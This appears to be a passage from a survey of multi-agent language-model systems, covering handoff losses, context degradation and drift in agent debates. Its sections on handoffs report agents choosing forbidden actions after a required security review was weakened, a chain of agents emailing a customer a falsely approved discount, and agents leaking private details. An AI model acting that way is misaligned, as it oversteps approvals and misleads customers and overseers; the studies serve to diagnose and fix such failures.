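In the four-answer example, the right-hand side is one half. A model that misreads the full context 60% of the time would therefore do worse than a team whose last agent reads the one-bit message correctly and guesses between the two remaining answers.

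Rewriting a text can reduce *e* even though it adds no information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information for readers who have only a limited set of prediction methods: how much the text improves the best prediction those methods can make. An encrypted message, the paper's main example, contains as much information as the original for a reader with unlimited computation, but almost none for a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information for the second reader.

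Processing can make information easier to use, and this has been described as a violation of the Data Processing Inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating any. The inequality still holds for an ideal reader, but no equivalent theorem holds for a limited one.

Chu and Shen observed a small case of this with language models. One agent had a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries, and another needed one of them. When the first agent sent the whole table in a compact code of 256 tokens, the reader, Qwen3.5-27B, found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases, although the message contained the answer. When the first agent first learned which entry was needed and sent only that, the reader was right in all 25. The reader also answered all 25 correctly from the full table when the researchers raised its reasoning allowance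 from 4,096 tokens to 32,768. Only three cases changed, but the improvement suggests that the reader had needed more computation.

*LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) tested agents that each saw part of a situation and had to reach a joint decision. With GPT-5.1 and no tools, they scored 80.3 after discussion, while a single agent with all the observations scored 91.7, as Tran and Kiela's argument would predict. But when every agent in the discussion had all the observations, the team scored 95.5. The team's advantage over the single agent can't come from better information, since both had the same observations. It might come from the discussion or from the extra computation it requires.

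Mathematics is a purer case because a well-posed problem contains everything needed to determine its answer. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a benchmark called ArXivMath. Agents working independently solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a system that organised the work in phases solved 78%. The phased system explored alternative approaches and had a team check each promising answer, whereas a simpler system tended to stay with one line of reasoning. These scores don't separate the effect of organisation from the effect of any extra computation. They are still compatible with the theorem, which allows any improvement in how well the models use a problem statement.

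Part of the argument holds for real models if the single agent has the same total budget as the team. It could then write the same plan, intermediate results and messages in one context before answering. This is roughly what happened when Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues had one agent play every role, and the scores were mostly similar. But this shows only that a single agent can simulate the team. A model prompted to think step by step may do something else, such as stop early, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Simulating the team also gives the agent a longer context than any team member has, which is harmless only if the model can use all of it.

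### What happens when the context degrades

Tran and Kiela tested that last assumption by damaging the text the model worked from. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B on the four-hop questions of MuSiQue, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. They deleted some of the words, replaced some with a mask symbol, replaced some with random vocabulary, or added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

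| Change to the text | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% deleted | 24.5 | 22.1 |
| 50% deleted | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| 70% deleted | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 30% masked | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| 50% masked | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 70% masked | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 30% substituted | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% substituted | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% substituted | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 10 distractor sentences | 25.7 | 22.8 |
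| 20 distractor sentences | 25.4 | 23.2 |
| 30 distractor sentences | 25.6 | 23.3 |

The team overtakes the single agent when 70% of the words are masked or substituted, but only by 1.1 points with masking and 2.5 points with substitution. The 95% intervals for the two systems touch in the masking test but are separate in the substitution test. When words are deleted, the team is 0.3 points ahead at 50% deletion but behind again at 70%. Distractor sentences barely affect either system, and the single agent stays more than two points ahead.

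According to the procedure in the paper's appendix, this test left the question intact. The model wrote its reasoning, the software damaged that reasoning, and the model then answered from the damaged version. This differs from The Decoder's description of a test with corrupted input text, and from the paper's main text, which describes changing the context "before inference". The experiment therefore measures how much each system depends on its own written reasoning, and provides little evidence about how it copes with a long or messy document.

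Tran and Kiela's other results suggest that damage to the team's reasoning did little harm because the team's accuracy hardly depended on that reasoning. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that a structured team can filter out errors and stabilise reasoning that would otherwise go astray. With only 100 thinking tokens and no damage, the team scored 22.0%, less than a point below its score with 1,000. The single agent gained six points from the longer reasoning and lost all six under 70% substitution. The team also had some protection, since the software damaged the reasoning before each worker wrote its output and apparently left the output itself alone.

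In ordinary use, contexts degrade because they get long. In a pilot test in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gpt-oss-20b solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The share of wrong numbers stayed near 5%, but the irrelevant text made the model less likely to follow an instruction, far back in its context, to include an answer line. The share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5% (51 responses), and 47 of the 51 had the right number.

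The paper also models the trade-off between long contexts and handoffs. If a model's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows, the single agent never loses, as Tran and Kiela concluded. If accuracy does fall, a fresh agent avoids some errors by starting with a short context, but the handoff causes others. In the simplest version, each token of context adds λ to the cost of a step, where the cost is roughly the chance of failure when that chance is small. Each step adds *k* tokens, each handoff note is *s* tokens long, and each handoff adds a cost of *h*. A chain of agents that do one step each then beats a single agent when the number of steps exceeds

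2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*)

With illustrative values of 0.02 for *h*, 0.000005 for λ, 300 for *s* and 400 for *k*, this comes to 21.5, so the chain does better at 22 steps or more.

To test the model, the researchers had gpt-oss-20b keep the running balance of a ledger. Some transactions reversed or released earlier ones and identified them only by number, so gpt-oss-20b needed the history. In a single conversation, it got 2.7% of steps wrong when the context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. In the other arrangement, a fresh agent took over every five transactions with a short note from the previous agent. The table shows the percentage of 100 ledgers for which each arrangement got the final balance exactly right.

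| Transactions | Single conversation | Fresh agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The two arrangements had the same token limit for each step, but the notes didn't count toward it. The fresh agents generated about twice as much text as the single conversation at 20 transactions, and about the same amount at 100. The model had predicted that handoffs would become worthwhile at around 10 transactions, but the experiment didn't test that length.

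In a separate test of the handoff, the model processed the first twelve transactions once and the next five twice, both continuing the conversation and starting afresh from a note. Excluding percentage fees, which depend on the previous balance, it got 5.2% of the later steps wrong with the full history and 2.0% wrong with a note averaging 183 tokens. The model made fewer mistakes with the note even though the note could contain no more information than the history. The gain comes from the shorter context and doesn't require a team, since a single agent could write itself the same note and clear its context.

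## What gets lost when one agent hands work to another

A handoff can fail because the message leaves out a requirement or presents it as optional. It can also fail when the receiving agent gets all the facts but combines them wrongly.

The clinic problem can go wrong in each of these ways. In the original example, the planner drops the words "of the patients who cancelled", so the second worker counts everyone. If the planner had instead written "report the number of patients seen, and mention cancellations if useful", the instruction would still refer to cancellations, but the worker could return 190 without violating it. The aggregator could also receive the full question, learn that 30 patients cancelled and 10 of them were seen, and still answer 20 by subtracting 10 from 30. Sending the question again could restore a missing condition, but it wouldn't prevent the wrong subtraction.

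### Summaries keep facts and drop conditions

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured what survives when one agent summarises a conversation for the next. They wrote 36 workplace scenarios that mixed facts the next agent needed, such as times and names, with private details and rules for using those details, such as "do not include in the final report". A language model then scored each fact and rule from 1 (intact) to 0 (missing). The table shows the average scores.

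| Model | Rules, ordinary handoff | Rules, 40-word limit | Rules, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

When summaries were limited to 25 words, they left out between 25% and 39% of the rules entirely, depending on the model, and none of the facts. That limit is severe, and ordinary handoffs kept most of the rules. But the researchers' own scenarios may understate the problem, because the score for rules fell to 0.28 under compression when they applied the same test to 493 transcripts from another benchmark.

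One possible explanation is that models treat rules as background. To test this, Wang and colleagues changed the rules' label from "context" to "instructions" and kept their wording the same. Scores rose or fell by about 0.07 at most, so the label made little difference.

They also followed 12 scenarios through three handoffs. When each agent received the whole previous note, the later handoffs did little further damage. When agents recalled only part of it from memory, the score for rules fell by 0.38 with GPT-5-mini and 0.28 with DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third.

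These rules are about privacy, whereas the condition in the clinic problem determines the answer. But a sentence still makes sense when either is left out, which probably matters for summaries. For example, "Report the number of patients seen" looks like a complete instruction without the condition.

### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

A requirement can also stay in the message but stop having any effect. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, distinguish "semantic availability" (the information is still there) from "operational preservation" (it still restricts what the next agent may do). In their main example, a reviewer finds that a document needs a security review before anyone sends it outside the company. In the handoff, the review is described as a formality that can wait until afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and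 asks to send the document anyway.

The experiment used invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, in which one action was forbidden until someone resolved a problem. A reviewer with the full record first identified the problem. A second model call wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action. The third call received the task's goal and the handoff, but not the full policy. The main test had 1,296 runs with MiniMax-M2.7, two sizes of Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without thinking. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

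| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward in full | 0 | 0 |
| Left approval for a later agent to settle | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Summarised it over several steps | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8 | 0 |

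The middle column counts omissions as well as losses of force. After several steps of summary, for example, the condition that had to be met was itself missing or weakened in 73.6% of handoffs, so much of the 97.2% is probably ordinary omission.

The researchers designed the handoffs to put requirements under pressure, so these rates don't show how often requirements weaken in everyday use. They also told the final agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and to proceed despite mere caveats, so an agent that chose the forbidden action after a requirement had become a caveat was partly following instructions. The models differed greatly. Across all conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking weakened or lost the requirement in 70.4% of runs, and the larger Qwen model did so in 16.2%. GPT-5.4-mini weakened or lost it in 22.7% but never chose a forbidden action.

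Tests of repaired handoffs give the best evidence that an agent can receive a constraint without following it. Sun and colleagues gave each of 64 handoffs to two final agents, which chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it, and a safe alternative to the same handoffs, the rate fell to zero. In a related test, an instruction to stop alone reduced the rate from 81.2% to zero, whereas naming the unmet condition reduced it only to 73.4%.

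Telling the final agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, from 85.2% to 1.6%. But this didn't change the handoff, so any other agent that relied on it would get the same weakened requirement.

Wang and colleagues found that wording had a similar effect. They gave agents a private detail with rules of varying strength about disclosing it, and counted how many of 48 outputs revealed the detail. With no rule, GPT-5-mini revealed it in 44. The instruction "use discretion" reduced this only to 35, but "please consider not disclosing" reduced it to 6 and a direct prohibition to 2. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek were 38, 24, 5 and 2.

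### How a chain of agents invented an approval

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, followed one qualification through a longer chain of agents. A finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer. Only a pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked it. Six agents then turn the meeting into summaries, a customer database record, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. Only the first agent receives the transcript. The researchers ran the workflow 150 times, with ten models and five sets of conditions.

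The first summary dropped the manager's hedge in 137 of the 146 cases that could be assessed, but no more than 3.3% of documents at any step got the scope of the discount wrong. In 38 of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval.

One run shows how the false claim formed over five handoffs:

1. The first summary dropped the manager's hedge.
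2. The database entry gave the request a review status, although nobody had submitted it.
3. The next document still said that approval was needed.
4. So did the one after it.
5. An agent merged the different versions into an email that presented the discount as approved. The same agent had earlier recognised that approval was missing.

Errors in the decision's status most often began in the database. Its status field had only four possible values, and none could express that one manager liked the idea but the committee hadn't been asked. In 50 runs, the database entry and the summary disagreed. The merging agent never flagged the contradiction, and in 41 of those runs it chose the version that sounded more like a commitment.

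Later agents caught many errors. Of the 96 runs with a false status somewhere in the chain, 60 ended without the error reaching the customer. In 35 of those, the agent that decided whether to send the email stopped it.

Ma and colleagues tested four changes to the workflow, with 30 runs each. The original workflow produced nine false emails. Telling agents to prefer the less committed version when documents disagreed reduced this to five and raised the number of accurate emails from 12 to 16. Removing the end-of-quarter deadline also reduced false emails to five, but largely because agents sent fewer emails overall, and accurate ones fell from 12 to eight. Requiring a query to the approver reduced false emails to seven. Adding fields to the database increased them to 12, possibly because agents took a completed field as a sign that someone had done the check. With so few runs, any of these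 differences from the original could be due to chance.

The researchers then strengthened the check run before each email is sent, to stop emails from describing unfinished approval steps as complete. In a new test, agents sent all 20 emails, and three were false. That test used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the original runs, so it doesn't show how much the stronger check reduced the error rate.

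### When the facts arrive but the answer is wrong

Some tasks begin with the facts already divided among agents. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 programming-style tasks equally among 2 to 100 agents and let them decide what to send to whom. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a partial result from each of the others. In the middle group, such as running totals, agents mainly need data from their neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, an agent may need data from every other agent. Testing each task with three models, six team sizes and three ways of communicating took 1,620 experiments. The success rate was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

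The researchers also gave all the data to one agent. The table compares the success rates for GPT-OSS-120B in per cent. The amount of data grows with the size of the team.

| Team size | Easiest: one agent | Easiest: team | Middle: one agent | Middle: team | Hardest: one agent | Hardest: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
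| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The single agent got much worse as the data grew, which is the usual reason for dividing data among agents, but the team did worse at every size. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because every team member had to submit the complete answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail when they have to combine what they have received. Agents often found a sensible pattern of communication. When 20 of them looked for the largest number, for example, they sent nearly all their messages to one agent, which acted as the collector. But in 86 of the roughly 300 runs whose logs the researchers classified, agents had received all the data and still computed the wrong answer, such as one that submitted 619 when the answer was 620.

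But more often, in 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. Those agents lacked facts they needed, so failing to combine facts wasn't the only problem. In 90 runs, agents ended with different answers. A run could have more than one of these problems.

The paper also relies on a gap between partial credit and full success. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek earned 88.0% partial credit but succeeded only 62.0% of the time. Partial credit on these tasks is the share of agents whose answer is close enough to the correct one, so the gap could appear whenever most agents in a team are right and a few are wrong, whether or not any agent failed to combine the data. The logs are better evidence, and they support the more modest conclusion that combining the facts is one of several common problems.

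Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test with much less data and no difficult calculation. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have decided the choice for the right one. The agents discussed the options, then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other Claude models between 17% and 36%. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

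The choice was therefore easy once all the facts were in one context. Anthropic compares the result with research on human groups, in which people either never mention the facts that only they have or stop raising them once a consensus forms. The published scores don't show how often each happened among the agents.

### Sending the original question again

The simplest fix is to include the original question in every handoff. For the clinic problem, this adds roughly 50 tokens to each call. It adds far more if the question comes with a long document, because each agent has to process the document again.

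The evidence for this fix is mostly indirect, because none of these experiments compares the same team with and without the question. Tran and Kiela's sequential team received the question at every step and still did worse than the single agent at most budgets.

The question also contains only the requirements that the user stated. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the final agent had the task's goal but still chose forbidden actions, because only the reviewer had seen the policy requiring approval. Passing on the reviewer's finding in full prevented every failure. Keeping a record of requirements throughout the task would extend this approach to multiple handoffs.

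A model given the full source text may still break the rules in it. When Wang and colleagues gave one agent the original conversation, with all its rules, GPT-5-mini revealed private details in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 11. After a handoff that stated the rule explicitly, GPT-5-mini revealed them in two and DeepSeek in one. A good handoff can therefore work better than the original text, even though it can't contain more information.

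### Using typed fields

A typed field is a slot in a message that must hold a particular kind of value, such as a number or a choice from a list. In the clinic problem, the planner's message could have a required field called "patients to count", with the value "only those who cancelled". Software can reject a message if that field is empty, but it can't easily detect that a phrase is missing from free text.

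In *Know the Ropes*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) built teams in which each agent had precisely defined inputs and outputs and a program controlled the order of work. One of their tests was the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. GPT-4o-mini working alone solved 60% of problems with three items and none with eight. A team of three such agents, all using the same model, solved 18% of the three-item problems and 4% of the eight-item ones.

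The main cause was the trimmer, an agent that often made mistakes when removing combinations that were too heavy. After Li and colleagues trained it on 1,200 examples, the team of agents solved 95% of the three-item problems and 70% of the eight-item ones. The typed fields had passed the trimmer's wrong output to the next agent as reliably as they later passed its correct output. The final scores depend on the extra training and the choice of a known algorithm, so they don't measure the benefit of the fields.

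Other experiments come closer to measuring what is lost in a handoff. In Sun and colleagues' first table, keeping a fixed set of fields reduced the share of weakened or lost requirements from 97.2% to 27.8%, and forbidden actions from 31.9% to zero. Wang and colleagues attached a list of the people allowed to see it to each fact. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek revealed no private details in 48 outputs each, and Qwen revealed some in four.

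Those lists came from the researchers' answer key. When they reversed the entries, GPT-5-mini revealed private details in 44 of 48 outputs, the same number as with no rule. With 5% of the entries wrong, GPT-5-mini revealed details in two outputs and DeepSeek in three. With 30% wrong, those counts rose to 11 and 15. In practice an agent may have to fill in the fields, and it can make the same mistakes there as in a summary.

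Software can sometimes fill them in instead. In another workflow that Ma and colleagues tested, an assistant asked a specialist agent for information on behalf of an employee, and restricted details reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. To fix this, they had software attach the employee's identity and permissions to each request and reject requests without them. No restricted details got through in 20 new runs, although these again used only GPT-5.6 Sol.

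The main drawback is that a developer must decide in advance what the fields can record. The database in the discount example had typed fields, and its four status values contributed to the false approval.

### Passing on the full trace

A trace is the complete record of an agent's work, including its reasoning, tool calls and failed attempts. An agent that passes on its trace doesn't have to choose what matters, but the next agent must process all of it.

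*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One model started each task and another took over partway through. The second model always received the edited files. It also received either the full trace, a summary by the first model, or neither. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem for tasks that lasted long enough for a handoff.

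| Handoff | Full trace | Summary | Files only | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2%, $1.61 | 71.8%, $0.75 | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.2%, $0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5%, $0.36 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 83.7%, $0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.8%, $0.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0%, $0.41 | 79.8%, $0.43 | 75.4%, $0.43 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

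When a stronger model took over from a weaker one (the first two rows), it did best without the trace, probably because the trace led it into the weaker model's mistakes. When a weaker model took over, the stronger model's trace helped. A summary did about as well as the full trace in all four cases, and when Haiku handed work to Opus, the summary cost less than half as much.

Many reasoning teams use the same model in every role, so neither direction matches them exactly. *Handoff Debt* (2026) includes a closer case, where one Qwen agent took over an interrupted programming task from another. The second agent needed 43% to 59% fewer steps (by the median) with a trace or notes than with the files alone. Across the whole study, the gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent than the reductions in work.

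Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends passing on a short extract when a subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens and most of them are irrelevant to the main task. In its example, one agent looks through a customer's order history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. An extract suits a lookup, where the sender can tell in advance which facts matter. It is riskier when a condition becomes important only at a later step, because the receiving agent can't tell that the extract left it out.

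## Drifting away from the question

Problem drift is the gradual movement of a discussion, or of one model's chain of reasoning, away from the user's question. It takes several steps, each of which may look like a reasonable reply to the one before. Drift can therefore be harder to find in a log than a requirement lost in a handoff, which a reader can trace to a single message. It can happen even when every agent has the full question in its context.

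### What counts as drift

Suppose three agents debate the clinic problem and first agree on the correct answer, 10. One objects that this answer ignores how full the clinic was. The others take up the objection and count the week's appointments, and two turns later they all agree on 190. The agents are now counting all the patients seen that week, even though the problem still includes the words "of the patients who cancelled".

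An agent that calculates a third of 30 as 12 has made an arithmetic error, but it is still answering the right question. A planner that leaves out the condition about cancellations has dropped a requirement at one handoff. If the user later asks for all patients seen, the user has changed the question, and 190 is correct.

*Agent Drift* (2026) uses a similar term for something else, the change in agents' behaviour over hundreds of separate interactions. Its figures, such as a median of 73 interactions before the change becomes detectable, come from a simulation rather than from runs of real agents.

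Drift is harder to detect when the discussion later returns to the question. If the clinic debate continues and the agents return to 10, the drift has only wasted time and tokens. Someone who checks only the final answer will miss it, and checking after every turn will reveal it only if the agents changed their answer along the way.

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, check after every turn. They give the group's current answer a score *S* between 0 (wrong) and 1 (correct), and define the change at turn *r* as

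FOCUS(*r*) = *S*(*r*) − *S*(*r* − 1)

The changes in score over several turns add up to the last score minus the first, because the scores in between cancel. A debate has drifted if this total is negative, and has recovered if the total later returns to zero or above. In the clinic debate, the move from 10 to 190 changes the score by −1 and the move back changes it by +1, which returns the total to zero, so the debate drifted and recovered.

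FOCUS therefore measures the loss of a better answer, whatever the reason. An arithmetic slip that changes the answer from 10 to 12 counts as drift. FOCUS stays at zero if the agents discuss staffing for five turns while their agreed answer remains 10, or if they start with 190 and never change it.

### How often debates lose a better answer

The term "problem drift" goes back to Becker's (2024) thesis, *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, which compared discussions among three agents with a single chain of thought. On translation from German, the single model scored 36.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while the discussions scored between 24.9 and 30.0. In some discussions, the agents offered several alternative answers when the task asked for one. Becker related this to "task drift", in which material in the context changes what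 a single model does.

For the later study, Becker and colleagues had three copies of Llama 3.1 70B discuss each question for seven turns and vote on an answer after each turn. A separate prompt gave the agents expert roles suited to the question, such as a professional translator and a native speaker. At every turn, each agent received the task, the current answer and the previous turn's messages, so the drift can't be due to agents no longer having the question. They also received an instruction to improve the current answer. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two turns, leaving at least five more turns in which they could change an answer they had already accepted.

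The table compares the answers after the first and seventh turns. The last column gives the share of drifting debates that recovered. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Ended worse | Ended better | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 69.5 | 26.5 | 19.8 |
| Summarising news (XSum) | 54.1 | 37.9 | 19.0 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 69.9 | 13.2 | 8.5 |
| Questions that need planning (StrategyQA) | 5.8 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
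| Filling a blank (WinoGrande) | 8.6 | 6.8 | 39.4 |
| Algebra word problems (AQUA-RAT) | 4.7 | 3.8 | 39.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.7 | 8.1 | 23.3 |
| Mixed knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 8.7 | 4.0 | 25.9 |
| Everyday morality (ETHICS) | 8.2 | 5.7 | 45.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 11.8 | 6.1 | 44.7 |

The rates are higher if we count every debate that drifted at any point. The paper's headline figures are 76% to 89% for the three generative tasks, in which agents write a text, and 7% to 21% for what the paper calls high-complexity tasks. In its detailed results, the rate for summarising is 74.6%, slightly below the headline range. The 21% is for the instruction-following test, IFEval.

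Much of the gap between writing and the other tasks comes from the scoring. The researchers scored written texts by similarity to a reference, so a small change of wording can count as drift, while on a multiple-choice question drift counts only when a right answer becomes wrong. In one translation, an agent proposed replacing "statement" with "claim" and "arrogant" with "presumptuous". The changes were unnecessary, but the result still translated the sentence.

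Accuracy on the six multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly over the seven turns. By the paper's counts, the drop was 0.6 points on GPQA, 4.6 on MMLU-Pro, and in between on the other four. On GPQA, 59 of 677 answers got worse and 55 got better, which looks more like indecision about hard questions than steady drift away from them.

A supplementary test with GPT-5 mini gave a much higher figure, with 209 of 355 MMLU-Pro answers ending worse. But no question stayed correct through all seven turns. Such a capable model should keep at least some easy answers correct, so it seems more likely that the software misread answers than that the model drifted on that scale.

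### What the experts found in the transcripts

Eight experts in language processing, all doctoral students or research assistants, read excerpts from 170 drifting debates. Each excerpt contained the turn in which the score fell and the turn before it. The experts could give an excerpt several labels, and they found a lack of progress in 60 excerpts (35%), low-quality feedback in 45 (26%) and a lack of clarity in 43 (25%).

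A lack of progress means that the agents repeat themselves or argue in circles. Becker and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't change an answer. But agents with nothing new to add tend to propose small changes, some of which make a good answer worse.

The label closest to drifting from the question is "task non-compliance", which covers going off topic and ignoring instructions. The experts applied it to 35 excerpts, about a fifth, and found none of the listed problems in another 29. Only one expert labelled each excerpt, so the rate of agreement between experts is unknown.

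Some transcripts do show agents drifting away from the question. In one, the agents had to complete a sentence saying that Jan dusted the dresser more often than the fan because one of the two was easier to reach. Two agents correctly chose the dresser. The third reasoned that the fan was harder to reach and chose the fan. In the next turn the other two agreed, and the group voted for a sentence ending "because the fan was harder to reach". That sentence makes sense, but the agents had changed the question's "easier" to "harder" to fit their answer.

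Deference also played a part. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debating models often switch from right to wrong answers in response to other agents' reasoning, even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones. This can explain why the other two agents followed the third, but the third had changed the question before they deferred to it.

### Whether longer reasoning causes drift

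Becker and colleagues found less drift on some tasks that take more reasoning steps, the opposite of what we would expect if long reasoning caused drift. StrategyQA and AQUA-RAT, which they class as complex because they take more steps, had drift rates of 6.6% and 8.4%, compared with 14.9% for the simpler WinoGrande. All three use right-or-wrong scoring, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The researchers suggest that agents with several steps to work through have less room for needless changes.

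These rates also depend on how many answers were correct after the first turn, since only those can be lost. Agents ended with a wrong answer in about 6% of those cases on AQUA-RAT, 7% on StrategyQA, 12% on WinoGrande, 14% on MMLU-Pro and 21% on GPQA. GPQA also had the lowest accuracy after the first turn, at 42%. The number of steps therefore doesn't predict drift here, but agents may give up a correct answer more easily when the question is hard for them. Even the complex tasks need only a few steps, so these results are weak evidence about problems that need dozens.

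The length of the discussion is distinct from the length of the solution. On MMLU-Pro, scores fell most in the second turn, when the agents first revised their answer. The average drop in that turn was 2.3 points, and scores fell by another 0.3 to 1.0 points in each later turn.

In Becker's thesis, where agents could stop when they agreed, long discussions helped on StrategyQA but hurt on translation. On StrategyQA questions where the agents agreed in the first turn, they scored 62.2% and a single model scored 57.8%. On questions they discussed for four turns or more, the agents scored 69.1% and the single model 44.6%. In translation, the agents' score fell from 34.8 when they agreed in the first turn to 21.0 after four turns or more, while the single model's fell only from 38.1 to 36.6.

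This comparison comes from one run, and the agents' disagreements determined which questions were discussed at length. It still suggests that discussion helps when there is something left to work out and hurts when a good answer is available immediately. In the later study, where every debate had to run for seven turns, accuracy on StrategyQA fell by two points.

### Detecting drift and correcting it

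FOCUS requires the correct answer, which nobody has when a system is in use. Becker and colleagues therefore built DRIFTJudge, which uses the same language model as the agents to compare the group's answers from two consecutive turns and judge whether the later one is worse. On MMLU-Pro, it detected 57% of drift cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy was 91%, but high accuracy is easy to reach when most turns don't drift.

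After an alarm, a fourth agent called DRIFTPolicy advises the others. Its prompt lists the error types that the experts used as labels. The alternative is to delete the bad turn and regenerate it.

To test these two remedies separately from the detector, the researchers used the correct answers to trigger them. With no remedy, an average of 49.0 out of 373 debates drifted. DRIFTPolicy reduced this by 19%, to 39.7, and regenerating the turn reduced it by 27%, to 35.7, so most drift remained even with perfect detection. The researchers report in the abstract that DRIFTPolicy mitigates 31% of cases, which is more than either reduction here. In the conclusion, they link that figure to weaker agents, whereas these counts come from Llama 3.1 70B.

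The researchers also tested the remedies using DRIFTJudge to trigger them. Llama's accuracy after seven turns was 60.1% with DRIFTPolicy and 55.7% without it. But the debates with DRIFTPolicy already had higher accuracy after the first turn, at 63.3% against 60.3%, before any advice could have had an effect. With the smaller Qwen2 7B, DRIFTPolicy reduced the loss in accuracy over seven turns from 3.7 points to 0.1, but final accuracy was almost the same, at 39.4% against 39.2%.

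Ordinary debate with Llama scored 60.3% after one turn, about the same as seven turns with DRIFTPolicy. Stopping after one turn would take much less computation, but it would lose the corrections that later turns made on 4% of questions.

Later work has concentrated on when to stop a debate. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, describes a case in which the agents' first vote was correct but a flawed objection overturned it in the second round. It recommends ending a debate once all agents agree. This rule would also make shared mistakes final, and the paper reports that agents built on Llama 3.1 8B sometimes agreed with one another's errors from the start.

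*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a separate model to decide when to end a debate. It distinguishes over-deliberation, in which agents keep talking after they have found the right answer, from drift, in which the extra turns bring in distracting arguments. In its example, the untrained moderator let the debate continue until it settled on a wrong option, while the trained moderator ended it earlier with the right answer.

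After the debate ends, *DREAM* (2026) estimates each agent's confidence at every round from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. If an agent was clearly more confident in an earlier round, the judge receives that round's answer. This could recover a correct answer without anyone having to work out why the agent abandoned it, but only if the agent was more confident when it was right.

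### How a single model loses a correct answer

A model working alone can also state the correct answer partway through its reasoning but not end with it, which Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) call "answer drift" in *Know When to Stop*. In one example, a small reasoning model found the correct answer to a competition problem, 279, but kept checking it and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. This is answer drift without problem drift, because the model kept working on the original question.

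Wrong chains tend to be longer, but length doesn't fully explain why they recalculate the same numbers more often. Lee and colleagues grouped 960 chains by length and found that wrong chains did this more often than correct ones in every group except the longest. In the shortest group, wrong chains recalculated the same numbers 14.6 times per 100 words, compared with 4.9 for correct chains.

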